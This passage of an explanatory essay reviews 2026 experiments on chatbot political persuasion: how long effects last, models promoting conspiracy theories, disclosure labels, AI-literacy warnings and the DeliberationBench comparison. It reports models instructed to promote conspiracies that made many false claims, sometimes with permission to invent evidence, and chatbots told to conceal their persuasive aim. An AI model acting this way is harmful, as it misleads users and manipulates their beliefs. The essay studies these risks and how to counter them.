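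Eight weeks is long for an experiment but short compared with years of daily use, and it is unclear whether small effects would add up. Evidence from single conversations suggests that effects fade. In the *Levers* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A chatbot that repeats its case every week could counteract this fading.

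Kalla's chatbot also pushed each person away from what they already believed, so it pushed people with opposing views in opposite directions. A company or government with an agenda would push everyone the same way, including people with no firm opinion, and could slant many topics at once. The experiment does not estimate the effect of such a campaign.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is convincing for chatbots that people talk to about whatever they like, but less convincing for a slanted writing assistant, whose suggestions appear whenever the writer pauses.

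### Arguing for conspiracy theories

So far the models had argued for policies on which reasonable people differ. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could also make people believe things that are probably false. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed either to promote or refute it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

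| Model | Change in belief when promoting (points out of 100) | Change in belief when refuting | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

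On average, models arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. Standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as readily as the version without safeguards, and participants rated the models' arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them. These participants were initially undecided, though, and a firm sceptic would presumably be harder to persuade.

The third row shows what happened when Costello and colleagues added an instruction to GPT-4o's system prompt to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model's effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, while its effect when refuting them hardly changed. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory, often arguing against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was still only 64%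 of the standard model's.

The remaining effect suggests that fact-checking may not be enough, because a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out their context. The share of Claude's claims that were false was about half that of Grok's or Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief by at least as much.

An instruction to be accurate also protects users only if the operator includes it, so it matters more whether developers build the same restraint into the model. GPT-5.2 shows that this is possible. Costello and colleagues gave it the same instructions as Claude, Grok and Gemini, including permission to invent evidence, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

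After talking to the version of GPT-4o without safeguards, participants had a second conversation that corrected its false claims, and their belief in the theory dropped to 6 points below where it had started. With the newer models, promoting a theory affected what people were willing to post much less than refuting it did. The share who said they would post something in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a refuting conversation. It rose by about 9 points after a promoting conversation with Claude or Grok, which was not quite statistically significant.

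### Telling people what the chatbot is for

European law now requires most chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this disclosure makes chatbots less persuasive. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each chatted with a GPT-5.6 model about one of 60 policy positions on which people's opinions had shifted relatively far in the *Levers* study. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and to hide that aim. Only the notice on the screen differed between groups.

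| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A prominent label identifying it as AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label probably failed because people didn't need it to know that they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of people in every group knew, and 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The result therefore doesn't show that a label would be useless on a forum, where readers may mistake a chatbot's account for a person's.

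Disclosing the aim roughly halved the shift. People who were told the aim argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and favoured stronger penalties for it. Campaigns therefore have little reason to disclose the aim voluntarily, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosure to be binding and open to audit.

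The notice quoted the chatbot's aim, its method and its order to conceal the aim. Much of the notice's effect may have come from revealing the concealment. If so, a more candid campaign would lose less influence by disclosing its purpose. Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages. Outside an experiment, some people would leave after reading the notice, so the chatbot could not persuade them.

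An advantage of a general warning is that it can be given without knowing what a particular operator wants. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short text before a political conversation. In it, they explained that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may emphasise one side of an issue.

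Orchinik and Rand report that warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1% (95% confidence interval: 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second of their two experiments, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave no detectable extra protection. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

The estimate of one-half depends on how the results are combined. The overall reduction was 2.1 points, compared with an average change of 8.4 points without a warning. That would be a reduction of about a quarter, although the 8.4 is very uncertain. The warning clearly helped, but the size of its effect is less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

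A general warning worked here, although similar ones failed with slanted writing assistants. One possible reason is that people can see that a chatbot is a separate party arguing for a position, whereas a suggested phrase appears in the middle of the writer's own sentence. The subject may also matter. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce the effect of its arguments against their conspiracy beliefs, which still fell by 9 points. If that difference is real, warnings weaken one-sided political argument more than factual correction, which is what most people would want.

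### Models with no instruction to persuade

Most chatbots are not instructed to persuade, but discussing politics with them still shifts people's views. It is hard to tell when such a shift is harmful, since someone who learns how a policy works may have good reason to reconsider it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing these shifts with the effect of a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers survey the participants before and afterwards.

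Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls, held in the US between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, about either these proposals or, as a control, travel. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations about them. The control group showed no such association, so chatting with an AI doesn't explain it by itself. The six models had very similar effects.

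About 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of about 1 point on a 0-to-10 scale. That average ignores direction, so it includes the random variation that appears whenever people answer the same question twice.

The deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points, while conversations with the models left it practically unchanged (+0.03). This may be because a person alone with a chatbot never has to listen to someone from the other party.

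The comparison is reassuring about the direction in which the models moved opinion on these proposals, more than half of which were about chatbots themselves. It is weaker evidence about how they did so, because, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, a model could move people the same way as a poll by quite different means. They also advise against training models to score well on the benchmark, because a developer could then match the polls' results without giving users anything like deliberation.

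### How worried to be

People who see chatbot persuasion as a serious threat have good experimental evidence. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that chatbots shifted ratings of candidates by an average of 10 points in Canada and Poland shortly before national elections in 2025. In the US, the shift was just over two points in one candidate's favour. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which current models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

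Persuaders this skilled used to be rare and expensive, but a campaign can now run thousands at once. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, the companies that build the models could decide which positions they argue for. Voters would struggle to detect this, given how poorly participants recognised false claims.

Sceptics reply that attention is scarcer than good arguments. David Rand, who worked on the election experiments, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that it is hard to get people to engage with a bot at all. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 that used chatbots to text with voters, sometimes to change their minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7%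 of the voters contacted replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 12.9 points, as in the experiments against debaters, the average shift among all the voters contacted would be 0.2 points.

Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence because advertisements are not conversations and many other things affect elections. Cost estimates are more informative. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimated in their 2025 framework that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving would help a campaign but would hardly transform politics.

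The sceptics have the better case on campaigns that must first find an audience. Their argument is weaker when the user starts the conversation, because someone who asks a chatbot which party has the better tax plan is already giving the attention that campaigns struggle to get. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and some ask about politics. A slanted answer would reach people who want to hear it, as in the survey experiments, and would carry no notice of its purpose. The closest evidence is Kalla's experiment, which covered one economic policy. A similar test on candidates in the weeks before an election would show much more clearly whether the small effect holds when people are looking for advice.
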